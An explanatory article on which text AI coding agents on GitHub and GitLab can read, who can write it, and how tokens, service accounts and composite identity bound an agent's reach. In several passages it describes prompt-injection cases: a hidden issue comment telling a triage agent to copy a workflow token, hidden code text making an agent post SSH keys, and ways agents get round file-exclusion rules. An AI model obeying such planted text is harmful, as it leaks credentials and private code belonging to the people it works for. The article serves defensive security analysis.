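# What AI coding agents can read on shared code-hosting platforms, and who can write it

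## What coding agents read, and why outsiders' text matters

A coding agent is a language-model system that reads a software project and uses tools to edit code, post comments, sort bug reports or run commands. Many of these agents work on hosting platforms such as GitHub and GitLab, which store code and the discussion around it for many organizations. On most public projects, anyone with an account can report a bug or propose a fix.

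A coding agent that sorts bug reports has to read them, and strangers write many of them. The platform's permissions determine who may read a given file or discussion, but they are little guide to whether the text inside it deserves trust. If a bug report contains a strange demand, a language model may carry it out using whatever credentials it has, whereas a human programmer will usually ignore it.

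### Four kinds of agent

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) sorts the agents on GitHub by role. Issue triage agents handle new issues, which are entries in a project's tracker such as bug reports or requests. They label the issues, spot duplicates and set priorities. They typically start automatically when someone opens an issue, so they mainly read what that person typed. Code review agents read and comment on pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Some can also approve a change or ask for a revision.

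CI agents work inside continuous integration, the automated runs that build and test code. They have a command shell and access to the run's environment, which often includes credentials. They also read pull request titles and issue comments, and Nakibly and Babo recount earlier demonstrations in which researchers extracted credentials from commercial agents using only these. The last class of agents implements changes, either in the cloud after someone assigns them an issue or in a programmer's editor. These agents read issues, pull requests and the repository's files. Nakibly and Babo reserve the name "coding agent" for this last class, but it also fits all four, since they all read other people's text and act on it.

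An agent can read more than the item that started it. Many agents connect to an MCP server, a program that gives them tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, and fetch more issues and comments while they work.

Whose agent reads the text also matters. A project's maintainers write its README, the introductory file on its front page, and visitors' agents read it. Anyone can write an issue, however, and the maintainers' own agents read it. Nakibly and Babo expected attacks to concentrate in issues, where an agent that holds the project's credentials reads text written by strangers.

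### Repositories, groups and roles

A repository holds a project's code and files, along with each file's history. GitLab uses "project" to mean the repository and everything around it. Projects and members under one owner form a group, called an organization on GitHub and a top-level group on GitLab. GitHub's *About repositories* defines a fork as a new repository that shares its code and visibility settings with the original. An outsider who cannot change the original can change a fork, then submit a pull request (called a merge request on GitLab) asking the maintainers to accept the changes. The maintainers can refuse, but the proposed code and its description are on the platform as soon as the request is submitted, and a review agent may read them before any human does.

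Every project has a visibility setting. Anyone on the internet can read a public project, while a private project is open only to people with explicit access and, on GitHub, to certain members of the organization. Internal visibility lies between the two and differs by platform. On GitHub, it covers a whole enterprise account, which may contain several organizations. GitHub (2019) found that its first design for the setting led users to believe it covered only their own organization. On GitLab, according to GitLab's *Project and group visibility*, the setting exists only on installations that serve a single customer, not on the shared GitLab.com, and any signed-in user can clone an internal project unless an administrator has marked their account as external.

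A person's role in a project determines what they can do there. The table summarizes GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* and GitLab's *Roles and permissions*.

| Platform | Role | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Read | View and discuss; open issues; send pull requests from forks |
| GitHub | Triage | Label, assign and close issues and pull requests, without pushing code |
| GitHub | Write | Push code, merge pull requests, run automated workflows |
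| GitHub | Maintain | Manage the repository, short of sensitive or destructive actions |
| GitHub | Admin | Everything, including access settings and deletion |
| GitLab | Minimal Access | See limited information about the group, and no projects |
| GitLab | Guest | View and comment on issues, without pushing code |
| GitLab | Planner | Manage issues and milestones; view code changes |
| GitLab | Reporter | View code, create issues, generate reports |
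| GitLab | Security Manager | Manage vulnerabilities and compliance settings, without pushing code |
| GitLab | Developer | Push to unprotected branches, create merge requests, run pipelines |
| GitLab | Maintainer | Manage branches, pipeline settings and project members |
| GitLab | Owner | Full control, including deletion and visibility |

The important distinction is between people with write access, who can push changes to the repository, and people without it. Platforms often use write access to decide whom to trust. It begins at the Write role on GitHub and the Developer role on GitLab. People without write access still have many ways to put text where an agent may read it. GitHub's Read role lets them open issues, comment and, in public repositories, edit the wiki unless a maintainer has restricted it. On GitLab, people with no role at all can create merge requests in projects that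 accept outside contributions. People with write access on GitHub can also edit anyone's comments, so the person named above a comment may not have written all of it.

Some people can access a repository without belonging to the organization that owns it. GitHub's *Roles in an organization* calls them outside collaborators and gives consultants and temporary employees as examples.

GitHub also attaches a label to each comment, the author association, which describes how its author stands to the repository. GitHub defines eight values in its programming reference:

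- OWNER: the author owns the repository.
- MEMBER: the author belongs to the organization that owns it.
- COLLABORATOR: someone has invited the author to collaborate on it.
- CONTRIBUTOR: the author has committed code to it before.
- FIRST_TIME_CONTRIBUTOR: the author has not committed to this repository before.
- FIRST_TIMER: the author has not committed to anything on GitHub before.
- MANNEQUIN: the author is a placeholder for an account nobody has claimed.
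- NONE: the author has no association with the repository.

These labels are not permissions, though they are easy to mistake for them. A CONTRIBUTOR may be a stranger whose one-line fix the maintainers accepted years ago, and a MEMBER of a large organization may have only Read access to the repository.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a coding agent fetches an issue, the issue's text goes into the same sequence as the developer's instructions, and Nakibly and Babo note that the model has no reliable mechanism for telling them apart. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in content that the agent will read during its normal work. The agent may follow these instructions even if the attacker has no access to the agent itself.

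In one attempt that Nakibly and Babo found, from July 2026, someone filed an issue with the project for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. On GitHub it looked like an ordinary bug report about special characters in a key, but the raw text also contained a comment that GitHub never displays. In that comment, the writer addressed the project's duplicate-spotting agent by name and told it to copy the workflow's access token, the credential the workflow presents to GitHub, to a place where a later step could leak it. The writer didn't need a role in the project to file the issue.

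The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing user input to the database separately from the command, so that the database never interprets the input as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models may never have an equivalent fix. A model only predicts the next token, so it has no separate channel for data. Training a model to favour its developer's instructions helps, as does marking outside text as data, but neither gives the model a built-in separation between instructions and data.

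Not every planted instruction works. When Nakibly and Babo replayed 43 attacks from GitHub against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. But an attacker can try many times and needs only one success, and David C advises planning for some attacks to succeed. He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he says that with a language model they can only make confusion less likely and limit what a confused agent can do.

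### Two versions of the lethal trifecta

How much harm a confused agent can do depends on its other capabilities. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, because the agent then has no private data to leak, never reads the attacker's instructions, or cannot send anything out. Willison defines external communication broadly, to include loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click, since either can carry data out. His example from code hosting is GitHub's own MCP server, which combined all three capabilities because it could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, access private repositories, and create pull requests.

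GitLab has adopted the phrase but changed two of its three elements. In the June 2026 text of GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems*, the first element is access to sensitive systems, which includes modifying them as well as reading private data. The second is still untrusted content. The third is now autonomous action without approval, which includes external communication.

GitLab's new version covers some harms that Willison's does not. An agent that deletes issues or floods a project with comments does damage even if no data leaves, but Willison framed his three conditions around theft. He acknowledged the gap in *New prompt injection papers* in November 2025, where he welcomed a rule from Meta that also counts an agent's ability to change state. But GitLab's version is narrower when a person approves the agent's actions. Its wording implies that requiring a user to confirm every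 comment breaks the trifecta, whereas under Willison's version the agent can still send data out, with only the user's attention to prevent it.

GitLab does not apply its own version of the trifecta consistently. The risk table on the same page still lists external communication, and GitLab's verdicts seem to follow that row. Flows are agent tasks that run on a remote machine. GitLab considers the trifecta broken for them because a sandbox blocks outside traffic and because flows can write only within one top-level group. But no human approves a flow's actions as it runs, so the third element is present under GitLab's wording. For chat agents, where the user approves each write, GitLab considers the full trifecta present unless someone restricts the tools strictly. Willison's test is better for judging whether secrets can get out, and GitLab's wording is better for judging damage inside the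 group, so a team worried about both needs to use both.

### Dana's agent

Suppose a company has a group called acme with two projects, the private acme/billing and the public acme/sdk. Somebody else owns a public project called other/lib. Dana is a member of acme with write access to both of its projects. Sam is a contractor who has write access to acme/sdk only and is not a member of the group. Oz is an outsider with neither membership in acme nor write access to its projects. GitHub would label Dana's comments on acme/sdk MEMBER, Sam's COLLABORATOR, and Oz's NONE, or CONTRIBUTOR once Dana has merged a fix from Oz.

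A little shorthand helps with the counting; it belongs to neither platform and comes from none of the works above. Let R be the set of items an agent can read, where an item is a file or a thread (an issue or pull request with its comments). For each item r, let W(r) be the set of people who can write to r. The agent's exposure is everyone outside the group who appears in W(r) for at least one r in R. With G for the members of the group:

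exposure = (the union of W(r) over all r in R) minus G

Now let Dana's agent read with Dana's permissions, and assume that both public projects accept issues and comments from any account.

| What R contains | Who can write there | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| acme/billing | Members of acme with access | Nobody |
| acme/billing and acme/sdk | Members and Sam in the files; any account in the threads | Sam, Oz and every other outside account |
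| acme/billing and other/lib | The maintainers of other/lib in its files; any account in the threads | Sam, Oz, those maintainers and every other outside account |

Dana has permission to read every item in every row, so a read-permission check passes each time, even though exposure ranges from nobody to everybody with an account. The check limits R to what Dana may see but places no condition on W(r). When a project is opened to the public, the read check becomes trivial and the list of possible writers is at its longest.

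Cutting off the agent's access to acme/sdk would not help if it could still access other/lib, where people outside acme control the files as well as the threads, and nobody at acme can delete a hostile comment. This is the ordinary situation for a GitLab chat agent. As of June 2026, GitLab said these agents could read public projects in groups the user does not belong to.

Exposure measures the opportunity for attack, which few people take. Nakibly and Babo found about one attack per 3.3 million items. Exposure also misses some of the routes outside text can take. If Dana merges a pull request from Oz, Oz's words end up in a file that only people with write access can change. If a colleague pastes a customer's email into an issue in acme/billing, outside text enters a project with an exposure of zero.

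If Dana's agent can access acme/sdk, it can meet all of Willison's conditions without leaving the acme group. The private data is in acme/billing, Oz can supply untrusted content through an issue on acme/sdk, and the agent could leak the data by commenting on that same public issue. Restricting the agent's writes to acme would not prevent this, because acme/sdk is inside acme and anyone can read it.

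David C relays a simple rule that would close this gap, taken from an exchange between Willison and another programmer. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that had just read Oz's issue would then have no access to acme/billing, because Oz has none.

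## Whose permissions an agent uses

When an agent uses an access token on GitHub or GitLab, the platform checks what the token's account may do. David C's rule would instead make the agent's privileges depend on who wrote the text it is processing. The token's account is sometimes the user's own and sometimes one that a company has created for the agent. GitLab's scheme for its own agents combines the two.

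### Acting as the user

In the simplest arrangement, the agent acts as the person using it. With OAuth, a common standard for delegated login, the person signs in to the platform and approves the connection, and the platform issues a token to the agent's software. The token gives the software access to whatever the person can reach, within the scopes (broad categories of action) that they approved. On GitLab, the software can renew the token without another sign-in. GitLab says outside tools that connect to its MCP server, such as Claude Code, act "on your behalf".

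A personal access token does the same job without the sign-in screen. The user generates it in GitHub's settings and gives it to a program in place of a password. The token can't do more than its owner can, and it stops working if the owner loses access. As of September 2026, GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* listed two types, classic and fine-grained.

A classic token can access every repository its owner can, both in their organizations and in their personal account. Its scopes limit the kinds of action the agent can take, but they can't restrict it to a single repository. GitHub doesn't require an expiry date, though it removes tokens that nobody has used for a year. An organization's owners can restrict classic tokens' access to its repositories.

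A fine-grained token works with the resources of a single user or organization. Its creator can limit it to chosen repositories and particular permissions, such as reading code without changing it, and the organization's owners can require approval first. The token can last indefinitely unless an organization or enterprise sets a maximum lifetime. GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization* gives 366 days as the default maximum for the edition of GitHub that companies host themselves.

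GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens, but outside collaborators can reach an organization's repositories only with a classic token. If acme is on GitHub, Dana can give an agent a token that allows changes only to acme/sdk. Sam, as an outside collaborator, has to give it one that also gives access to every repository Sam can reach for other clients.

A narrow token also doesn't stop an agent from reading strangers' text. Every fine-grained token includes read access to all public repositories on GitHub, even while it waits for an owner's approval. If Dana selects only acme/billing, the agent can still read Oz's issue on acme/sdk, so anyone with an account can write text that the agent can read. Limiting the token does remove one way for information to leak, because the agent can no longer use it to post on acme/sdk.

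### Apps and workflow jobs

A GitHub App is a program with its own identity, which an organization installs on all or some of its repositories. The app signs a request with its private key, and GitHub returns an installation access token that expires after one hour. By default, the token has all the access the organization granted to the app, but the app can request fewer permissions or name up to 500 repositories for the token to cover. A triage app that acme has installed on both projects could request access to acme/sdk alone whenever it handles an issue from Oz. This comes close to David C's rule, but the app's developer has to build this restriction into the app.

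An installation token isn't tied to the person instructing the app. If Sam asks an app about acme/billing, GitHub checks only whether acme gave the app access to that repository. Unless the developer has added a check of Sam's permissions, the app may well answer even if Sam can't read the repository.

In October 2026, GitHub began letting agents built with the Copilot SDK, a developer toolkit, use installation tokens to call its AI assistant, Copilot, for an organization (GitHub, 2026). No user has to be signed in, and GitHub bills the organization. The feature is in public preview. The permission it requires covers requests to Copilot, so what such an agent can read on GitHub still depends on its other permissions.

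GitHub Actions, the platform's service for automated workflows, uses a narrower installation token called GITHUB_TOKEN. GitHub creates one at the start of each job, and it works only in the repository that contains the workflow. GitHub restricts it further for most pull requests from forks. The token expires when the job ends, or after at most 6 hours on GitHub's machines and 24 hours on the customer's own. To prevent loops, GitHub stops most actions taken with this token from starting another workflow. A CI agent that has only this token can't read the organization's other private repositories, even if an injected instruction tells it to.

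GitHub Agentic Workflows, which run agents inside Actions, used to need a developer's personal access token. By June 2026 they could use the per-job token instead, according to the DevOps.com article *GitHub Removes PAT Requirement for Agentic Workflows*. Mitch Ashley, an analyst quoted there, said the change moved authorization "off individual developers and into the organization's control plane".

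### Bots and service accounts on GitLab

On GitLab, a project access token comes with a bot user that belongs to one project and cannot be added to another. The token lasts until it expires or someone revokes it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses these tokens on GitLab.com for its cloud agents, which work on remote machines. According to Cursor's *GitLab*, someone with Maintainer access has to set up the connection.

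A service account is a non-human user that can belong to many projects, with a different role in each. As of November 2026, the owner of a top-level group on GitLab.com could create one, according to GitLab's *Service accounts*. The account can't sign in through the web interface and instead uses a personal access token, which by default expires within 365 days. GitLab always marks service accounts as external users, so they can't open internal projects unless someone adds them.

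Claude Tag is a beta product that lets people use Anthropic's Claude model from a workplace channel. Anthropic recommends a service account for it, because one token then covers every group the account belongs to. Adding the account to a group also gives it access to any project the group creates later, without further approval. Anthropic keeps the token in a proxy where the model can't read it. A planted instruction therefore can't make the model reveal the token, but the model can still use it. Someone in the channel can have Claude list a project's issues without providing credentials. The information they can get seems to depend on the service account's memberships rather than their own.

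### Composite identity

GitLab wanted its own agents to respect the permissions of whoever gave them a task, while keeping their actions distinct from that person's. In GitLab's *Composite Identity for Service Accounts*, the original proposal, the difficulty was that a service account gave an agent a name of its own but had no link to the person. GitLab's solution was to put both identities in one token. GitLab's *Agent Identity for the Duo Agent Platform* describes how the accounts come into being, and GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a page for developers, explains the token and the check:

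1. The owner of a top-level group enables a flow, and GitLab creates a service account for it in that group.
2. A maintainer turns the flow on in a project, and GitLab adds the service account to the project with the Developer role.
3. Someone starts the flow, for instance by mentioning the service account in a comment.
4. GitLab creates an OAuth token that the service account owns. One of the token's scopes is user:$ID, where $ID is the number of the person's account. If Dana is user 123, the scope is user:123.
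5. On each request, GitLab checks the service account and the person. The request succeeds only if both have permission.

Until at least December 2025, GitLab used one service account, @duo-developer, for a whole installation, rather than one for each group as it did later. GitLab warned in its design notes that a flaw in composite identity could affect every GitLab.com user if the accounts were global, whereas group accounts would limit the damage.

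The rule is an intersection. Let A(x) be the set of items that account x can read. If person h starts a flow with service account s, the flow's readable set is

R = A(h) ∩ A(s)

GitLab similarly limits a flow to the more restrictive of two roles, the user's and the service account's. If a Maintainer starts a flow whose service account is a Developer, the flow gets a Developer's permissions.

Now put acme on GitLab, with the service account added only to acme/sdk. Dana can read acme/billing but the service account can't, so a flow that Dana starts can't either. Sam's flow has the same reach as Dana's. They differ only if a maintainer turns the flow on in acme/billing too:

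| Service account added to | acme projects in reach when Dana starts the flow | acme projects in reach when Sam starts the flow |
|---|---|---|
| acme/sdk | acme/sdk | acme/sdk |
| acme/sdk and acme/billing | acme/sdk and acme/billing | acme/sdk |

In the second row, Dana's flow can read acme/billing even if Dana starts it from acme/sdk and has never used it in acme/billing. GitLab's user guide, *Composite identity*, gives a similar example. The maintainer who turned the flow on in acme/billing has therefore made it riskier to run in acme/sdk, where Oz can write. An owner of the top-level group can access every project in it, so when an owner starts the flow, only the service account's memberships limit which of the group's projects the flow can reach.

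GitLab's two pages differ on public projects that nobody has added the service account to, such as other/lib. As of December 2026, the user guide limited a flow to projects that the account "has been added to". The developer page requires only that the account have access, and everyone has read access to a public project. Since the developer page describes the check itself, it is safer to assume that both identities pass it and the flow can read other/lib. If so, the service account could have read acme/sdk without joining it, and membership there matters mainly for writing. The intersection narrows R but, like any read check, does not narrow W(r).

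GitLab's chat agents, whether in the web interface or an editor, don't use composite identity, so no service account limits what Dana's chat agent can read.

### Who counts as the author

Many companies require a second person to approve each change before it merges, and by default GitLab prevents people from approving their own merge requests. If the agent's account were the author, Dana could ask an agent for a change and then approve it alone. GitLab therefore makes the human the author of the merge request, even though the service account creates the commits and opens the request. GitLab considers prompting an AI system to write code equivalent to writing it yourself. It cites compliance frameworks such as SOX and ISO 27001, which typically bar people from approving their own changes for release.

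Git records an author and a committer separately for each commit. When a flow pushes commits from the command line, GitLab makes the service account the author and the human the committer. Projects can bar committers from approving a merge request, and that rule also applies to Dana because Dana is the committer.

In March 2026, GitLab called the service account the "primary author" and the human the secondary one. By December it had swapped the labels, although the service account still owned the token. As of late November, GitLab was also testing a change that would record the human who started a session as the author of the agent's notes.

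GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, makes commits that name Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. That person can approve the pull request, but as of September 2026, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* said this wouldn't count toward the number of approvals a repository requires.

An ordinary bot account doesn't come with this safeguard. In the Cursor forum thread *GitLab broken CI on Cursor created merge request*, a user describes merge requests that Cursor's bot opens itself. By GitLab's reasoning, the developer who prompted Cursor isn't the author of such a request and could approve it, unless the project has another rule that prevents this.

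Attribution is less help in tracing an injected instruction. If Oz's issue steers a flow that Dana started, GitLab's audit log will accurately show that the service account acted on behalf of Dana, without identifying Oz. The approval rule is more useful here because, if the project requires an approval, someone other than Dana has to look at the change before it merges.

### Runs with no human behind them

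Many flows start when someone triggers an event, such as by assigning an issue to the agent, and GitLab puts that person's id in the token. When a flow runs every night on its own, no person triggers it, so GitLab has no such id to put in the token.

GitLab's *Enable SAs to run system-triggered Duo flows without composite identity*, from August 2026, proposes a separate path for scheduled runs and system-generated events. The token would last one hour and have only the scope for GitLab's agent workflows, with no user:$ID scope. GitLab would issue it only if the service account is active, belongs to the project and comes from a group or project rather than the whole installation.

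When no person h starts a run, the readable set is A(s). Suppose the service account belongs to both acme projects. A flow that Sam starts can't read acme/billing because Sam can't. A scheduled run from acme/sdk has no such check, so it can read acme/billing no matter who set up the schedule. The August code reused the flow's existing service account, but by December GitLab's user guide described a dedicated account for scheduled automations, whose role was "the only limit" on what the flow could do. Companies can reduce the risk by giving that account access to fewer projects. GitLab's *Surface service account role in flow trigger and catalog UI* describes a warning, prepared for the settings page, that scheduled runs have no human oversight.

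The safeguard against self-approval is also weaker when no human starts the run, because GitLab then records the service account as both author and committer of the commits. GitLab's guarantee of human authorship is for runs that a human starts, so the person who wrote a nightly flow's instructions may be able to approve its work. GitHub avoids this by attributing an automation's pull requests to the automation's creator, who then can't approve them.

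### Too much reach or too little

A token for one project suits an agent that works only in that project, but companies often keep shared build templates in a separate project. In *Gitlab with repositoryDependencies*, another thread on Cursor's forum, a user describes a pipeline in project A that includes a template from project B. GitLab requires the account that triggers the pipeline to be a member of both projects. Cursor's bot belongs only to project A, so the pipeline fails every time the agent pushes a change, even though both projects are in the same group.

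The user tried listing project B as a dependency in Cursor's settings. That only copies B's code to the agent's machine, using another single-project token. The same account still pushes to A. The pipeline also needed Docker images and software packages from other projects, which the bot couldn't access either.

Cursor's staff suggested that a person rerun the pipeline, so that GitLab would use that person's memberships. This works, but the agent then can't finish its job alone. A participant in *Gitlab integration requires unreasonable access for teams* complained that a cloud agent couldn't even retry a failed pipeline. Another suggestion was to store a token for the whole group as a pipeline variable. This reintroduces a broad credential, and storing it there is risky because the pipeline will run code the agent writes. Staff in one thread also proposed adding the project to an allowlist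 for job tokens, but in another they explained that GitLab doesn't check that list when it includes a template.

Users found ways around the narrow token. One switched GitLab credentials while the agent's environment was being installed, but this worked only some of the time. Another noted that an agent on a developer's own machine can use the developer's credentials, but disliked this because the agent's work then looks like the developer's.

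Narrow tokens can also be awkward to set up. Creating one requires the Maintainer role, and one team refused to give its developers that much power over its repositories just to restrict their agents. The team also worried that bot accounts would pile up in its projects.

Several users asked Cursor to let a team choose one service account for all its agents. Cursor's staff called the request reasonable, but the thread was still open in mid-November 2026. Such an account would fix the pipelines if someone added it to the right projects. It would also give every developer's agent the same access, so Sam's agent could read any private project that Dana's agent needed. Composite identity would prevent that by checking Sam's permissions as well. GitLab lets outside services use it, such as Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant. The customer needs a Premium or Ultimate license, and someone has to configure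 two of the settings in code because GitLab's interface doesn't offer them.

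## Which projects, files and documents each kind of agent can read

An agent can read no more on the platform than its account has permission to read. Many products give the agent less access than that by default, and some also let it read things the platform doesn't control, such as files on the user's computer. The table shows the defaults for the main products, with the date of the maker's description if it is dated.

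| Agent | What it can read by default | As of |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab flow on a remote machine | What the person who started it can read in one top-level group; on GitLab.com, also public projects in other groups | June 2026 |
| GitLab chat in the web interface | Everything the user can read on GitLab, including public projects the user doesn't belong to | June 2026 |
| GitLab agent in an editor or terminal | The same, plus the user's computer and the internet | June 2026 |
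| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | The repository it is working in | September 2026 |
| GitHub's Copilot CLI, for the terminal | Local files in the directory where it starts and those below; GitHub through the user's login | July 2026 |
| Any assistant using the GitHub MCP server | Whatever its token can read | January 2026 |
| Claude Code using the GitLab MCP server | Whatever the user can read on GitLab | Undated |
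| Claude Tag | Whatever its service account can read | Undated |
| Cursor cloud agent on GitLab.com | The project its token belongs to, plus any projects listed as dependencies | November 2026 |

### GitLab's three environments

According to GitLab, a remote flow has the same access as the person who started it, but only within one top-level group. Composite identity further limits the flow to what its service account can also read. The group limit matters most to people who work for several organizations. Suppose Sam has another client, with a private project in its own group on GitLab.com. A flow that Sam starts in acme can't read that project, but Sam's chat agent can, because it has Sam's access to all of GitLab. If Oz plants an instruction in an issue on acme/sdk and Sam's chat agent follows it, the agent could read the other client's code.

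GitLab's statement that flows stay within a group applies to private data and writes. Flows can still read public projects outside the group. On multi-tenant installations such as GitLab.com, which many customers share, GitLab counts public resources outside the top-level group as a source of untrusted content in all three environments, including flows. Dana's flow in acme can't open a private project in another group or comment on other/lib, but it can read other/lib's issues, including any text strangers have written in them.

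GitLab's two pages on composite identity leave open whether a flow can read a public project that its service account has never joined. The June table suggests that it can. This matters less on an installation that serves a single company, where the public projects are mostly the company's own and colleagues write most of the text in them.

An agent is allowed to read more than it usually does. In November 2026, GitLab said that its chat agent and its software development flow, which writes code for a task, always have access to the project's Git-tracked files and the results of GitLab's search. Both can also read issues and merge requests when someone refers to them. In chat, the reference doesn't have to be exact. A user can ask for "the merge request about authentication", and the agent will search for one that fits, which may be one the user has never seen.

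Chat can also read commits, wiki pages and the logs of automated jobs. The software development flow can't read commits or wikis, and it can see only the status of a merge request's pipeline, not the logs. So a flow and a chat agent with identical permissions in acme/sdk would still read different kinds of text.

Agents in an editor or terminal can read files beyond the "local working directory" that GitLab's risk table adds to their access. According to GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools*, also from June 2026, the agent's file tools work only inside the project's Git repository and skip anything that matches the .gitignore list, which tells Git what to leave out. Developers often use this list for local password files. Shell commands can open files anywhere on the computer, including those on the .gitignore list.

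The agent can also read the environment variables of the user's shell session. These are settings that programs read when they start, and they often include credentials. GitLab withholds three, all tokens for its own services. If Dana keeps a key for the company's cloud provider in another variable, the agent can read it.

The user has to approve terminal commands, and this approval is the main limit on the agent's access to the rest of the machine. In headless mode, which runs the command-line agent without someone at the keyboard, GitLab approves them automatically. In an example from GitLab, a developer asks an agent in an editor to review a merge request on a public project, and text hidden in the code gets the agent to post the developer's SSH keys as a review comment. These keys give access to other machines and are normally stored outside any repository.

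### Is Copilot cloud agent still confined to one repository?

GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, as it stood in September 2026, says the agent can make changes only in the repository where someone started the task. By default it also reads only from that repository, but the repository's settings can let it read from others. GitHub's *Application card*, as it stood in July 2026, overstates the limit on reading when it says the agent "cannot access other repositories".

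GitHub says that, by default, it runs its MCP server alongside the Copilot cloud agent and connects it with a token that can only read the current repository. A repository administrator can substitute a token with broader access. GitHub warns that Copilot then uses the server's tools without asking for approval. The same settings apply to Copilot code review, so a broader token gives both agents that access.

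A substitute token may give the agent access to more than the administrator intended. Even a fine-grained token limited to acme/sdk and acme/billing would let the agent read other/lib, because other/lib is public. The agent would also have the same access whether Dana or Sam started it. Suppose an administrator of acme/sdk adds that token so that Copilot can check how the billing code uses the SDK. Sam can't open acme/billing, but has write access to acme/sdk and can start the agent there. The agent could then read acme/billing for Sam and put what it finds in a public pull request. On GitLab, composite identity would check Sam's permissions first.

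GitHub never shows the agent comments from people without write access to the repository, though the agent does see an issue from Oz if Dana assigns that issue to Copilot. The agent also can't read the organization's GitHub Actions secrets. According to GitHub, it receives only the secrets and variables that someone has configured for agents.

An agent can also receive material from elsewhere through a chat. According to GitHub, when a user starts the cloud agent from Copilot Chat on GitHub's website, the session includes the context of the chat. If Dana has just pasted part of acme/billing into the chat, a session on acme/sdk may start with that code in its input, without any change to a token. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that the cloud agent and Copilot Chat on the web and on phones would become a single experience under one policy.

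Then in October, GitHub (2026) released Copilot Projects as a public preview in its desktop app. A user describes a goal and adds repositories, design mock-ups, Slack threads or meeting notes, and Copilot runs as many agents as it needs. GitHub introduced the feature for work that spans several repositories, so the one-repository default still applies to a single cloud agent session but not to Copilot as a whole. If Dana adds both acme repositories to a project, the private billing code and the public SDK's discussions become context for the same work.

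GitHub limits Copilot CLI to the directory where the user starts it and the directories below, and it asks for permission before going further. If Dana starts it in a folder that contains every project on the machine, it can read them all. People who use its autopilot mode typically give it full permissions in advance so that it doesn't have to ask. The directory limit applies only to local files. A signed-in user can also use the GitHub MCP server and GitHub's code search through Copilot CLI, and what those return depends on the user's account.

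### Assistants from other companies

An assistant connected through the GitHub MCP server can read whatever its token allows. GitHub (2026) said in January that companies could run one shared copy of this server that forwards each user's OAuth token, so that people don't have to manage personal access tokens. GitHub still checks each user's token, so Dana's assistant could read acme/billing through the shared server, while Sam's would be refused.

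Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also has the user's access when it connects to GitLab's MCP server, so it can read about as much there as GitLab's own chat agent can. If the user belongs to five groups, Claude Code can read from all five. Claude Tag's access depends on its service account instead.

Cursor's cloud agents can read much less by default, because each token covers only one project. An agent working on acme/sdk has no credential for acme/billing unless someone adds one, so this is the best of the three defaults for protecting acme/billing. The restriction also broke some customers' pipelines.

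### Documents outside the code

Developers often explain a task outside the repository, for instance in a Slack thread or a Jira ticket. Copilot cloud agent accepts tasks from Slack and Microsoft Teams, and from the issue trackers Jira and Linear. When someone mentions the agent in a chat thread, it can read the thread's history. From a tracker, it can get the issue's details and activity timeline, according to GitHub.

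The pull request may be visible to people who could not read the thread that prompted it. If Dana mentions Copilot in a private Slack channel and asks for a fix to acme/sdk, a discussion among a few colleagues becomes input for a public pull request. GitHub asks customers to make sure their teams understand what they are sharing, and leaves the configuration to them.

An agent reads a connected service with the permissions of whoever signed in to it. In the Copilot app, users sign in themselves, so an agent connected to Slack, for example, should see exactly the channels that the user can see. Since November 2026, users have been able to renew an expired login to such a service without leaving the conversation (GitHub, 2026).

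According to GitHub, the cloud agent can't use remote MCP servers that rely on OAuth, which rules out the usual method of having each person sign in. A server that needs a login has to get its credential from the configuration, so everyone who starts the agent in that repository will generally use the same one. In GitHub's example, Copilot looks up the details of an error in Sentry, a service that collects errors from running software, before fixing it. If a company connected Confluence or Google Drive with a stored credential, the agent could read every document that credential opens, including ones that the person who assigned the task can't.

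Error reports can also include text from people without GitHub accounts, because they often contain whatever a customer typed just before the software failed.

The Copilot app's computer use feature lets the agent read and operate other programs on the desktop, including those that hold material with no connector. The feature is in public preview, and users have to switch it on. GitHub says Copilot asks for approval before it controls a program. Once approved, the agent works in a program where the user is already logged in, and neither a GitHub token nor a connector's credential limits what appears on the screen.

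GitLab's chat agent can read a page in a project's wiki when the user refers to it, using the user's permissions. GitLab's software development flow can't read wikis.

### File exclusion and its gaps

A team may want an agent to work on a project without seeing a few of its files, such as one that holds passwords. In GitLab's original plan for this, *Duo Context Exclusion*, an administrator would list paths, and none of GitLab's AI features (called Duo) should use the contents, whether to answer a question, review code or build a search index. The plan made one exception, because GitLab couldn't reasonably stop a user from pasting a file's contents into the chat.

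By November 2026, GitLab's promise was weaker, because it called file exclusions "best-effort only" when an agent runs. Maintainers of projects on GitLab's paid tiers can exclude files and directories, and GitLab applies the exclusions to chat and code suggestions, where its own software decides which files to read. An exclusion is a rule about a file's path, and it works only if the tool that fetches the content checks the path against the rule.

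Shell commands read the disk directly, without checking whether a file is excluded. For example, grep, which searches many files for a phrase, may return lines from an excluded file. Differences in capitalization can also defeat a rule. On Windows and macOS, a path with different capitals normally opens the same file, but it may not match the path that the maintainer entered.

The remaining gaps that GitLab lists are in its MCP server, so they affect outside agents such as Claude Code. The server doesn't check exclusions when it fetches the changes in a merge request. If Dana replaces a password in an excluded configuration file, the merge request shows the old and new lines, so an agent that fetches the changes may receive both passwords. The server's commit tool also doesn't check a file's original location when an agent moves it, so an agent with push access could move an excluded file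 to a path that no rule covers and read it there.

The merge request gap seems the more serious of the two. Moving a file requires push access and leaves a commit that a colleague might notice, but an agent asked to summarize a merge request can come across the password with no attacker involved, and reading it changes nothing in the repository. GitLab is tracking both problems and advises customers to review the tools and permissions they give to MCP clients that work with sensitive projects.

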